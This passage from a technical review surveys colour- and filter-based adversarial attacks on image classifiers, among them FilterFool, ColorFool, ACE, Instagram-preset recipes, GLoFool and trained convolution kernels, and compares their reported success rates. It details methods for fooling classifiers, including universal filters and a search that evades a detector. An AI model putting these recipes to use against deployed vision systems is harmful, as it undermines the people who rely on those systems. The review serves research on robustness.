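The table also shows that an attack can cause a large semantic error without using a semantic loss. BIM nearly matches FilterFool on the top label when it targets the label the classifier considers least likely, which is seldom in the same group as the original. But its reported semantic success falls from 95% for the top label to 75% for the top five and 58% for the top ten, compared with 100%, 97% and 95% for FilterFool with linear detail enhancement. The targeted attack raises the score of one distant label and can leave several dog labels ranked just behind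 it, while FilterFool lowers the scores of the whole group.

FilterFool's stopping rule nearly guarantees the 100%, just as EdgeFool's nearly guarantees its high success rate.

### Who decides what counts as a different group

The 11 groups come from *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), in which Tsipras and colleagues sorted the labels by hand with the help of WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The groups differ greatly in size and in how much their members look alike, and EdgeFool's results vary accordingly:

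| Group | Labels | EdgeFool images still in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 130 | 90% |
| Birds | 59 | 80% |
| Other mammals | 88 | 78% |
| Invertebrates | 61 | 70% |
| Reptiles, fish, amphibians | 60 | 67% |
| Vehicles | 68 | 64% |
| Food, plants, fungi | 63 | 57% |
| Structures, furnishing | 90 | 57% |
| Clothes, covering | 92 | 54% |
| Devices | 172 | 46% |
| Implements, containers, miscellaneous objects | 117 | 44% |

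(The percentages come from the counts that Shamsabadi and colleagues published for ResNet50.)

Group size alone doesn't explain the differences, since devices are the largest group and fewer than half of the device photographs stayed in it. Dogs resemble each other, so the easiest wrong label for a dog is usually another kind of dog. For a device, it may well be a container or a tool, which counts as a semantic error in the attack's favor even though a person might consider it trivial.

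Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the semantic success of the earlier attacks to confusion between devices and containers, but their counts only partly support this. Of the 1,123 photographs that EdgeFool moved to another group, 227 (20%) went from devices to implements and containers or the reverse. Merging the two groups would lower EdgeFool's semantic success from 37.4% to 29.9%.

WordNet doesn't determine how ImageNet labels should be grouped. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of tests for image classifiers, points out that WordNet organises words by meaning, not appearance. An earlier attempt to automatically derive 36 groups from WordNet produced groups of very uneven breadth, and two of them, "covering" and "commodity", shared 49 ImageNet labels.

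An attacker with a specific purpose may not need general label groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest splitting 365 scene labels into 60 private and 305 non-private ones. The attack would then succeed if a classifier no longer recognised a private scene as private, which is a more meaningful goal than making it confuse a device with a container. Their experiments cover only the ImageNet groups.

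The FilterFool paper includes a graded score, the Wu-Palmer similarity, which avoids fixed borders by rating two words on how close together they are in WordNet's tree. The paper counts an attack as damaging if the old and new labels score below a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and FilterFool does more damage than the other untargeted attacks. But this measure still depends on WordNet. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) says that matching labels to WordNet entries by hand is slow and error-prone, and that many distant pairs of labels have exactly the same score.

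Filus and Cruz-Duarte instead used language models to compare the label names, then ran five norm-bounded attacks on three classifiers. On average, the attacks reached the most similar label 46% to 56% of the time and the least similar label 39% to 44% of the time, depending on the similarity measure. The least similar labels were only somewhat harder to reach, which may help explain why FilterFool could change the group so reliably.

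Later researchers have faced the same problem with other kinds of attack. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, generated adversarial images from written instructions and found that unclear borders between concepts made success hard to judge. They used a label taxonomy, much as FilterFool does. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) deals with models that describe a picture in words and have no fixed list of labels to group. It scores how closely the model's description of the adversarial image matches its description of a target image, and counts a similarity above 0.5 as success. It also reports results for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, which shows how much the success rate depends on the cut-off. FilterFool's semantic loss would need adapting for such a model because it requires a logit for every label.

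Even with a perfect grouping, semantic success on the source classifier would be weak evidence of success on other classifiers. ResNet50 assigned all the pictures made for it with non-linear detail enhancement to a different semantic group, but ResNet18 did so for only 22% of them. The source classifier is also not always the easiest to fool. A filter that Warnecke and Rieck optimised for Inception, another image classifier, fooled a ResNet almost three times as often as it fooled Inception.

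## Attacks that tune colour curves and preset photo filters

FilterFool can copy almost any filter, but none of its network's weights, about 32,000 in total, corresponds to a control in a photo editor. Other attacks adjust such controls directly. They search for settings of a hue slider, a colour curve or a preset's strength that change the classifier's label, and the simplest attack adjusts only two numbers.

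### Random colour shifts

The SemanticAdv attack, described in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), changes an image's colours using two random numbers. It represents each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). It adds one number to the hue of every pixel and the other to the saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. People tend to name objects by shape, so Hosseini and Poovendran expected viewers to still see the same object in different colours.

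Half a turn of the colour wheel changes a tan pixel (red 200, green 120, blue 60) to a medium blue (60, 140, 200), which might be acceptable on a wall but not on a face. Brightness can also change even when value stays constant. The same half turn changes bright yellow (255, 255, 0) to deep blue (0, 0, 255), which looks much darker.

The first try changes only the hue. The range for the saturation shift then widens steadily over up to 1,000 tries, so the attack tends to find small saturation changes before large ones. It is a black-box attack because it needs only the predicted label after each try. The search can succeed even when few settings change the label. If each try had an independent 0.5% chance of changing it, at least one of 1,000 tries would succeed 99.3% of the time.

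Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images with ten labels. It cut the accuracy of VGG16, a 16-layer network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try fooled the network on more than 14% of the images. That try is a random hue change, so it is the closest thing in the paper to a plain-filter baseline. The remaining successes came from further tries. A targeted version reached the chosen label 35.4% of the time, so it could push an average image to about three of the nine wrong labels.

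### Keeping skin and sky natural

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) kept the random search but restricted the colours. A segmentation network first assigns every pixel to one of 150 kinds of region. The attack treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive because viewers would notice odd colours there. It works in Lab colour space and never alters the lightness L. It leaves people unchanged, shifts vegetation only towards the green side of the a scale and the yellow side of the b scale, and keeps sky and water on the green and blue sides. All other regions may take any colour.

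Suppose the b values in a patch of sky range from −40 to −15, where negative means blue. The shift can be anywhere from −88, which moves the bluest pixel to the end of the scale at −128, to +15, which moves the least blue pixel to a neutral 0. The program picks a random shift from this range and multiplies it by the fraction of its tries already used, so halfway through the search the actual shift is between −44 and +7.5.

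The ranges describe typical skies and plants, so they can be wrong for a particular photograph. A sunset has positive b values, and the rule only allows it to become bluer, so late in the search it could lose its orange. The result also depends on the segmentation. If the network labels an arm as part of a sofa, the attack can turn the arm green.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran a version without the natural colour ranges, which makes it possible to measure what the ranges cost. These are the success rates on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

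| Attack | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 88.9% | 93.1% | 99.4% |
| ColorFool without colour ranges | 94.8% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 93.4% | 99.5% |

With the ranges, the attack did about three percentage points worse on ResNet50 and lost less on the other two models. On CIFAR-10, though, the restricted version did slightly better on ResNet50, at 97.5% against 95.6%. The loss is probably small because most photographs have large areas, such as walls and furniture, that the attack can recolour freely.

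The researchers ran ColorFool 500 times on each of 13 photographs to see how much the result depends on chance. For a given photograph, most of the runs ended with the same wrong label, even though the random colours differed from run to run.

### Bending a colour curve

Random tries become wasteful when an edit has many settings. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, replaced them with gradient descent on a colour curve. Their attack, ACE, divides the range of pixel values from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces. Each piece i has a setting θᵢ, the amount by which the output rises across that piece. For a value x in piece k, the output is

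F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (K·x − (k − 1)) · θₖ

The curve's settings are each between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Black and white therefore stay unchanged, and a brighter input cannot come out darker than a dimmer one.

If the four pieces of a colour curve are set to 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, a pixel value of 0.60 falls in the third piece, which runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The first two pieces contribute 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The value is 40% of the way through the third piece, since 4 × 0.60 − 2 = 0.4, so that piece adds 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. The output is 0.68, which means that 153 becomes about 173 on the usual 0–255 scale.

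Applying this curve to all three channels of the tan pixel changes 200, 120 and 60 to 211, 146 and 84, a lighter and paler tan. Every pixel of the same original colour changes the same way, wherever it is in the picture, so the curve can't add speckles to flat areas.

When all the settings equal 1/K, the curve is a straight line and the picture does not change. ACE penalises departures from that line:

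total loss = margin loss + λ · Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)²

For the four settings above, the squared differences from 0.25 are 0.01, 0, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.015. Zhao and colleagues used λ = 5, so the penalty is 0.075. Closing the gap of 0.8 in the eagle example would easily outweigh this penalty.

ACE's margin loss has a lower limit, unlike the loss printed in the EdgeFool paper. It reaches this limit once the wrong label leads by a chosen amount, and the optimiser can then reduce the total loss only by moving the curve back towards the straight line.

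The penalty is weaker than it may seem from λ = 5. The experiments used 64 pieces. Splitting each of the four pieces in the example into 16 equal ones gives the same curve but reduces the penalty from 0.075 to about 0.005, because squaring shrinks small differences more than large ones. Even the harshest curve, which turns nearly every pixel value into 0 or 1, would have a penalty of just under 5. The penalty therefore discourages unnecessary changes but cannot guarantee a moderate edit. Still, Zhao and colleagues got unrealistic colours when they removed it.

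They also found that success rose slightly with the number of pieces, which they attributed to finer control. Some of the gain may come from the penalty, which weakens as K grows unless λ grows with it.

The ACE paper counts K settings in total and applies the curve to red, green and blue in parallel, which suggests one shared curve. However, *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes ACE as treating the three channels independently. The difference matters to anyone rebuilding ACE because a shared curve always leaves grey pixels grey, whereas three separate curves could tint them.

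### What gradient descent adds

Zhao and colleagues ran ACE on 1,000 photographs with ImageNet labels, for at most 500 steps each. Its success rate ranged from 93.2% on Inception-v3 to 99.9% on AlexNet, and was 98.3% on ResNet50. On 600 photographs of privacy-sensitive scenes, the success rate was at least 99% on all three classifiers.

They then searched the same curve settings at random. Gradient descent did better with far fewer steps. ACE improved as the number of pieces, K, grew, while random search got steadily worse. If only a tenth of each setting's range were useful, random search would get four independent settings right once in 10,000 tries and eight right once in 100 million. The gradient shows how to change every setting at once, so extra settings give ACE more options without making the search impractical.

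The price is white-box access, which SemanticAdv and ColorFool do not need.

Zhao and colleagues sketched two variations, with example pictures as the evidence for both. The first replaces the penalty with the squared distance to a picture already edited by an Instagram filter, so the curve imitates that filter's look while lowering the margin loss. This is FilterFool's idea with a colour curve in place of the network, and the published examples imitate the Hefe and Gotham presets. The second gives each region of the picture its own curve and penalty. In a photograph of a cat on a blanket, constraining the cat's colours tightly and letting the blanket's change gave the more realistic result, since blankets come in many colours.

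### From a penalty to a fixed limit

The same researchers redesigned the attack in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, which they first submitted in November 2020 and revised until June 2023. The new version, Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), sets a hard limit on how far each filter setting may move. With the four-piece curve, a limit of 0.05 would keep every setting between 0.20 and 0.30, which would rule out the example's first setting of 0.35. No pixel value could then move by more than 0.10, or about 25 levels, with the largest shift at mid-grey.

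This is an L∞ limit, as in FGSM, but on the controls rather than the pixels. It lets attackers and defenders refer to the same set of edits. A researcher can state which curves are allowed, search that set as hard as possible and report how often the classifier fails. With ACE, two photographs can end up with very different amounts of editing because the penalty trades off against the logits. Zhao and colleagues warn that without a clear set of allowed edits, researchers may miss the strongest attack and overestimate how robust a classifier is. They also added a study of how acceptable people found the pictures.

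### One sequence of presets for many photographs

The attacks so far find new settings for each photograph. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, looked for one recipe that would work on almost any photograph. MOE stands for multi-objective evolutionary, and the ingredients are imitations of five Instagram presets:

- Clarendon brightens bright areas, darkens dark ones and slightly raises saturation.
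- Juno strengthens reds and yellows.
- Reyes brightens the picture and fades its colours.
- Gingham lowers the highlights and saturation for a dusty, vintage look.
- Lark brightens the picture, strengthens blues and greens, and weakens reds.

A candidate recipe has two parts. A list of whole numbers encodes which presets to apply and in what order, and a second list holds two settings for each preset. Intensity controls the effect itself, such as how much red and yellow Juno adds. Strength blends the result with the picture that went in:

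output = (1 − s) · input + s · filtered picture

If a preset would raise a pixel value from 120 to 180, a strength of 0.5 gives 150. The researchers limited the settings to ranges they chose by looking at edited pictures.

The search runs on two levels. The outer level keeps ten recipes and makes new ones by joining the start of one to the end of another and sometimes swapping in a different preset. For each new recipe, an inner search adjusts the intensities and strengths. Baia and colleagues compared three inner searches: a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates lists of settings; an evolution strategy, which tries several small random changes and moves in the direction that scored best; and a tournament, which changes the settings at random and keeps the winner.

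This doesn't need the classifier's gradient, because the program only applies a recipe to some images, submits them to the classifier and counts how many labels change. The presets, like FilterFool's target filters, can be any code that returns an image.

The search also favours recipes that evade a detector, which flags an image if simple clean-up operations change the classifier's output too much. Each recipe therefore has two scores, the percentage of images that fool the classifier and the percentage flagged. The program ranks recipes by comparing them on both scores instead of adding the scores. A recipe that fools the classifier on 60% of images with 3% flagged is better on both scores than one with 55% and 5%. A third recipe with 70% and 8% is neither better nor worse overall than the first, so the program can keep both.

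The recipe works across images because the program scores recipes on batches of 100 images. A combination that works on only one image scores poorly, so the search keeps combinations that work on many kinds of image. With the default settings, finding a recipe takes roughly 90,000 image queries if the inner search scores each candidate on a whole batch. The attacker can then edit any number of new images without querying the classifier again.

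Baia and colleagues used a small convolutional network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They searched for a recipe on the first 200 images and applied it unchanged to the other 9,800.

| Inner search | Labels changed, 200 search images | Labels changed, 9,800 new images |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 70% | 63.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 68.5% | 63.8% |
| Random tournament | 61% | 56.3% |

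The small drop on the new images is good evidence that the recipe generalizes. The 64% rate is well below that of the per-photograph attacks, but those can use whichever edit works best on each picture.

The contribution of the careful search is less certain. The random tournament came within eight points of the best result, which suggests that stacking five presets causes much of the attack's effect even without that search. Counting how many labels the presets change at ordinary settings would settle the question, but the experiments did not measure this.

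The number of presets mattered more than the type of search. With the evolution strategy, three presets changed 46.5% of the labels on the search images, four changed 43.5% and five changed 70%. A recipe could use each preset only once, so every five-preset recipe contained all five, and the outer search could choose only their order, from 120 possibilities. Few people apply five presets to one photograph, so the combination may be unfamiliar even though each preset is familiar. At 32×32 pixels, it is also hard to judge whether a picture would pass as an Instagram photo.

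A follow-up, *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Baia, Milani and Poggioni, 2021), added a measure of image quality to the search. Baia (2023) extended the approach in the One-for-Many attack, which also optimises several Instagram-inspired filters.

### Attacks that can recolour more freely

Three other attacks change colours without using a standard editing control. They differ mainly in which pixels have to change together.

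ReColorAdv, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), replaces each colour in an image with another, so, as with ACE, pixels of the same colour change identically. ACE's new red level depends only on the old red level, but ReColorAdv bases the change on the whole colour, so it can alter orange tones and leave equally red purples alone. It sets the replacements on a grid of sample colours and interpolates between them. A penalty keeps neighbouring colours moving in similar directions, and the change to each pixel is capped. The attack was stronger and its changes were harder to see when it worked in CIELUV, a colour space designed to match human perception, than when it worked in red, green and blue.

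cAdv, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), keeps the lightness of the photograph and discards the colour. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures then recolours it, guided by colour hints at a few points. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions. Two grey walls in the same picture can now receive different colours, which no colour curve allows. The network tends to produce smooth colours that follow the outlines of objects. In one targeted example, a green tint over the whole picture pushed the classifier towards "golf cart", probably because most photographs of golf carts contain a lot of grass. Zhao and colleagues point out that cAdv can also leave odd colour stains, and that it works only on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

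Natural Color Fool takes its colours from real photographs. Yuan and colleagues built a library with 20 sets of typical colours for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. The program segments the photograph, picks a set at random for each kind of region and mixes the sets in proportion to area. It then recolours the photograph to match the average and spread of the mixture:

new colour = T · (old colour − photograph's average) + target average

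T is a 3×3 matrix that stretches and mixes the three Lab values. Suppose T only multiplies differences from the average b by 1.5, and the average b is 5 in the photograph and −10 in the target. A pixel with b = 15 is 10 above the photograph's average, so its new value is 1.5 × 10 − 10 = 5, a weaker yellow. Although the program segments the picture to choose plausible colours, it applies the same formula to every pixel, whether in a face or the sky behind it.

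The program tries 50 mixtures and keeps the one that brings the source classifier closest to a mistake. It then uses gradients to adjust each entry of T by up to 0.2. It repeats the whole process ten times and keeps the best result. On Inception-v3, the full method fooled the classifier 83.8% of the time. The rate was 66.1% without the gradient adjustment, 70.5% without the ten repeats, and 51.6% without either.

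Yuan and colleagues ran all these attacks on the same 1,000 photographs:

| Attack | Search | ResNet18 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.1% | 11.4% | 19.2% |
| SemanticAdv | random | 93.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| ColorFool | random | 93.0% | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| ReColorAdv | gradient | 98.6% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| cAdv | gradient | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ACE | gradient | 99.4% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
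| Natural Color Fool | both | 92.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |

These figures count every wrong label, including those that the classifier already gave the unedited photographs, so they are somewhat higher than success rates that count only changed labels. Natural Color Fool, which was designed to fool other classifiers, is among the weaker attacks here. The paper argues that earlier attacks gave up too much freedom in order to look natural.

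The results also depend on who runs the attack. On Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues measured 79.3% for ReColorAdv with its usual limit and 89.2% with a looser one, compared with 96.2% in the table. They measured about 65% for ColorFool after 1,000 tries, compared with 84.1%. Differences in counting explain only part of these gaps, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another.

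### Fewer settings, less room

An edit with few settings is easy to recognise, because a person can name it and reproduce it with the same sliders. It also gives the attacker fewer ways to change the image.

| Attack | What it adjusts | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | hue and saturation of the whole picture | 2 |
| ColorFool | a and b in vegetation, water, sky and everything else | up to 8 |
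| Instagram presets | intensity and strength of five presets | 10, plus the order |
| Natural Color Fool | matrix and target average | 12 |
| ACE | colour curve | 64 |
| EdgeFool, FilterFool | network weights | about 32,000 |

A recognisable edit is not always a natural-looking one, as SemanticAdv's hue shifts show.

Having few settings hardly limits an attack on ResNet18, where even SemanticAdv succeeds more than 90% of the time, but the limitation is clear on stronger classifiers. In *GLoFool*, Agarla and Cavallaro (2024) tested several of these attacks and one of their own on two more accurate networks, ConvNeXt-L and the vision transformer DeiT-B.

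GLoFool uses six common editing tools: contrast, saturation, a tone curve, sharpening, vibrance (which boosts mainly the duller colours) and sepia. On each try, it applies all six to the original image in random order and at random intensities. It then segments the image and shifts the a and b values of each region by a random amount. The maximum shift grows with every try, and in the quality version, GLoFool-Q, it reaches 32 after 750 tries and 64 after the full 1,500. The other version, GLoFool-T, uses stronger filters and twice the maximum shift to improve transfer to other classifiers. Both versions need only the classifier's label.

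| Attack | ResNet18 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 92.3% | 74.9% | 48.7% | 73.3% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 82.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.7% | 84.0% | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| AdvCF | 97.5% | 92.9% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| GLoFool-Q | 93.6% | 88.1% | 64.2% | 79.6% |
| GLoFool-T | 99.6% | 98.2% | 90.6% | 98.0% |

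On ConvNeXt-L, the attacks with the fewest settings fail about half the time, while ACE succeeds on 97% of the photographs. Part of ACE's lead over SemanticAdv and ColorFool comes from its use of gradients, but Natural Color Fool also uses gradients and succeeds on only 56.8% with its 12 settings.

The range of each setting matters as well as the number of settings. ACE and AdvCF both use gradients to adjust a colour filter, and the main difference is that AdvCF has a fixed limit. On ConvNeXt-L, AdvCF's success rate was 21 points lower than ACE's. The limit seems to have made the changes only slightly less visible, since the average colour difference from the original was 36.8 for AdvCF and 38.2 for ACE, on a scale where 0 means no change. The trade-off is clearer between GLoFool's two versions. GLoFool-Q had an average colour difference of 24.7 on ConvNeXt-L, compared with 34.3 for GLoFool-T,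 but its success rate was 26 points lower.

All six of GLoFool's tools are in ordinary photo software, but GLoFool combines them with a separate colour shift for every region, which makes the result much harder to recognise as a filter than a single curve. ACE's curve is simpler and needs no segmentation, but finding it requires white-box access.

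## One small convolution kernel applied to every image

EdgeFool trains about 32,000 network weights for each photograph, and GLoFool may need 1,500 tries. Warnecke and Rieck looked for a single small kernel that an attacker could apply to any photograph. Their kernel has nine weights per colour channel, or 27 in all. Their May 2026 preprint describes two attacks. One uses a standard edge filter with no training, and the other trains the kernel against a classifier.

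### Adding or subtracting edges

The untrained attack uses the Sobel filter, which finds edges in a greyscale copy of the photograph. A kernel with the rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1) measures change from left to right, and the same kernel turned on its side measures change from top to bottom. The edge strength is √(h² + v²), where h and v are the two results. Where a grey wall of value 102 meets a white door of 220, h has a size of 4 × 118 = 472 and v is 0, so the edge strength is 472, compared with 0 in the middle of the wall.

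The attack multiplies the edge strength by a number μ, then adds the result to all three colour channels or subtracts it from them. Subtracting darkens the outlines. The example pictures use values of μ from 50 to 750. These would turn nearly every outline black if the edge values kept their normal size, so the program presumably scales the edge values down first.

The idea comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that some maps are closely related to the gradient under certain conditions. Warnecke and Rieck reasoned that if edges resemble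 saliency maps, and saliency maps can equal gradients, then adding edges to an image might work like one step of FGSM.

Both links are weak. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps most similar to edges, which come from guided backpropagation, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random, so they reveal little about the classifier. Maps of the plain gradient, which an attacker needs, did change.

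Warnecke and Rieck compared maps from layer-wise relevance propagation with Sobel edges. Ancona and colleagues proved that one version of this method produces a map equal to the gradient multiplied by the pixel values if the network's only non-linear function is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Suppose one pixel has a value of 200 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has a value of 10 and a gradient of 0.1. The map shows 2 for the first and 1 for the second, although the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second. Adebayo and colleagues found that the photograph's structure tends to dominate such products, which may explain why the maps look like edges.

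Edge strength also has no sign, whereas FGSM brightens or darkens each pixel according to the sign of the gradient. If edge strength approximated the gradient, adding it would raise the classifier's loss and subtracting it would lower the loss. In the experiments, both worked about equally well, and subtraction worked slightly better. The attack probably succeeds because it damages the outlines, regardless of the gradient's direction.

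### The Sobel attack against plain noise

Warnecke and Rieck tested VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet V2, a newer collection that uses the same labels as ImageNet but none of its images. All three models were about ten years old by 2026.

They measured the size of each change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / typical change)

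The typical change is the square root of the mean squared change. A lower PSNR means a larger change. A PSNR of 30 corresponds to a typical change of 8.1 brightness levels out of 255, and a PSNR of 20 corresponds to 25.5 levels.

At a PSNR of 20, the Sobel attack changed 27% of VGG's labels. For comparison, Warnecke and Rieck darkened the pixels by random amounts until the PSNR matched. This noise fooled VGG more often than the Sobel attack did, ResNet equally often and Inception slightly less often. Warnecke and Rieck point out that the noise changes every pixel, while the Sobel attack changes only those near edges. This difference may matter to a viewer, but it doesn't support the claim that edges are an especially good place to attack.

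Other untrained patterns may work better. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested two kinds of regular computer-generated texture, Perlin noise and Gabor noise, on five ImageNet classifiers. On average, a randomly chosen pattern fooled them on more than half of 5,000 photographs. The percentages are not directly comparable with the Sobel results because the photographs and the set of classifiers differed.

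### Training the kernel

The second attack keeps the convolution but lets an optimiser choose the weights. It minimises

−Σ loss(x + x∗k) + λ · ‖k‖²

Here x∗k is the result of sliding the kernel k across the photograph x, and the sum runs over all the training photographs. The minus sign makes the optimiser increase the loss, which is high when the classifier no longer favours the label it gave the unedited photograph. ‖k‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalises large weights. The kernel often succeeds with λ = 0 but distorts the picture heavily, and it hardly ever succeeds with λ = 0.1.

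Warnecke and Rieck trained on up to 3,000 photographs, going through the set 25 times, and kept another 2,000 for validation. They could not aim for an exact PSNR, so they trained kernels with many values of λ and picked those whose PSNR was closest to what they wanted.

Training the kernel requires white-box access because the optimiser needs gradients from the classifier. According to the preprint's introduction, the filters "do not require the gradient information", but this is true only after training. Applying the finished kernel takes nine multiplications per pixel value, or about 1.4 million for a 224×224 image.

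Training several kernels and adding their outputs would gain nothing. Convolution is linear, so x∗k₁ + x∗k₂ equals x∗(k₁ + k₂), which a single kernel can produce. For the same reason, the final image x + x∗k is the output of one filter whose kernel is k with 1 added to the central weight.

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) had already trained neural networks to turn photographs into adversarial ones in a single pass. Warnecke and Rieck counted between 3.4 million and 233.7 million parameters in those networks, so even the smallest had about 126,000 times as many as the 3×3 kernel.

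### What the ResNet kernel does to a picture

These are the weights that the optimiser found for ResNet's first colour channel:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.54 | 0.80 | −0.53 |
| Centre | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Bottom | −0.51 | 0.81 | −0.53 |

Warnecke and Rieck divided the weights by the largest one before publishing them, so the real weights are the published ones multiplied by an unknown scale c.

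In a flat area, all nine pixels have the same value, so only the sum of the weights matters. The sum is 0.10, which changes each pixel by 0.10c times its value. A checkerboard whose pixels alternate between +1 and −1 gets a much stronger response. At a +1 pixel, the centre contributes −1.00, the four side neighbours −3.21 and the four corners −2.11, for a total of −6.32. At a −1 pixel, the total is +6.32, so the kernel pushes every pixel towards the opposite value.

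The effect on a real texture depends on c. Take a wall with a fine checkerboard texture of 100 and 104:

| Scale c | Darker pixels | Lighter pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 100 | 104 |
| 0.1 | 102.3 | 103.8 |
| 0.5 | 111.4 | 102.8 |
| 1 | 122.8 | 101.6 |

A small scale smooths the texture, while a large one swaps the light and dark pixels and makes the contrast about five times as strong. Few photographs contain much texture this fine, so a typical change of 25.5 levels probably required a scale near the bottom of the table or beyond it.

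Warnecke and Rieck noticed that the kernel resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, a standard filter that responds to fine detail. They also list the plain Laplacian as a sharpening filter, but it sharpens only when the software subtracts its output. The attack adds the output of its kernel. With every kernel scaled so that its largest weight has a size of 1, the comparison is:

| Kernel added to the picture | Centre | Sides | Corners | Response to a checkerboard |
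|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet kernel | −1 | about 0.80 | about −0.53 | −6.3 |
| Laplacian of Gaussian | −1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −4 |
| Laplacian | −1 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| Sharpening (Laplacian with its sign reversed) | +1 | −0.25 | 0 | +2 |

True sharpening strengthens the existing checkerboard, while the ResNet kernel counteracts it. At a straight vertical outline, however, the ResNet kernel acts much like sharpening. Its columns add up to −0.25, 0.61 and −0.26, so where the wall meets the door, it darkens the last column of wall pixels and brightens the first column of door pixels. The Laplacian of Gaussian does not respond to a straight vertical outline because each of its columns adds up to zero.

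The first-channel kernels for the other classifiers also barely respond to flat areas, with sums of 0.05 for VGG and 0.03 for Inception. Their checkerboard responses are weaker, at −4.3 and −2.4. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that convolutional networks are sensitive to regular wave patterns. A preference for fine regular patterns would fit that finding, since a checkerboard is the finest such pattern an image can hold. Warnecke and Rieck say that nobody has yet explained how their kernels work.

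### How often the trained kernels succeed

Warnecke and Rieck varied the kernel size and the number of training photographs, with the PSNR fixed at about 20:

| Kernel | Training photographs | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100 | 56% | 18% | 10% |
| 3×3 | 1,000 | 75% | 46% | 32% |
| 3×3 | 3,000 | 80% | 51% | 31% |
| 5×5 | 100 | 77% | 50% | 28% |
| 5×5 | 1,000 | 92% | 69% | 45% |
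| 5×5 | 3,000 | 94% | 68% | 48% |

Increasing the number of training photographs from 100 to 1,000 helps a lot, but going on to 3,000 adds little. Kernel size matters more at that point. On ResNet, a 5×5 kernel trained on 100 photographs does about as well as a 3×3 kernel trained on 3,000.

Training clearly improves on the Sobel attack, though 100 photographs may not be enough. According to the preprint, training on 1,000 photographs gave twice the Sobel attack's success rate on ResNet and three times its rate on Inception, which implies Sobel rates of about 23% and 11%. The 3×3 kernels trained on 100 photographs reached only 18% and 10%.

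The preprint's abstract gives a range of 30% to 80% for its 3×3 kernels, which the table supports. The introduction gives 45% to 94% for the same kernels, but that range matches the 5×5 kernels. The preprint also claims that blurring filters cannot match the attack at the same PSNR, but its evaluation has no results for blurring.

A much older attack did better with smaller changes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for one fixed noise pattern to add to every photograph. The program goes through a set of photographs and checks whether the classifier still gives each one its original label. If it does, the program adds the smallest further change to the pattern that fools the classifier on that photograph, then trims the pattern so that no value exceeds 10 levels. On six classifiers, the patterns changed between 77.8% and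 93.7% of the labels on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A limit of 10 levels keeps the PSNR above 28, compared with about 20 for the kernels. However, the fixed pattern has many more numbers to adjust than a kernel, because it sets every pixel value separately.

### Many photographs, few wrong labels

Warnecke and Rieck also counted the wrong labels ResNet gave to images filtered with a 5×5 kernel trained on 1,000 photographs. At a PSNR of 30, "window screen" accounted for 39.1% of the successful attacks. The next most common labels were strainer, spider web, harp and shopping basket. All five objects have meshes, thin parallel lines or a weave, so the kernel may be adding a texture that ResNet associates with them.

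At a PSNR of 20, the top labels were swing (20.1%), mountain bike (10.4%), dung beetle, pinwheel and paddle. The two lists have no labels in common. The preprint has the placeholders "X" and "Y" in place of the total numbers of wrong labels.

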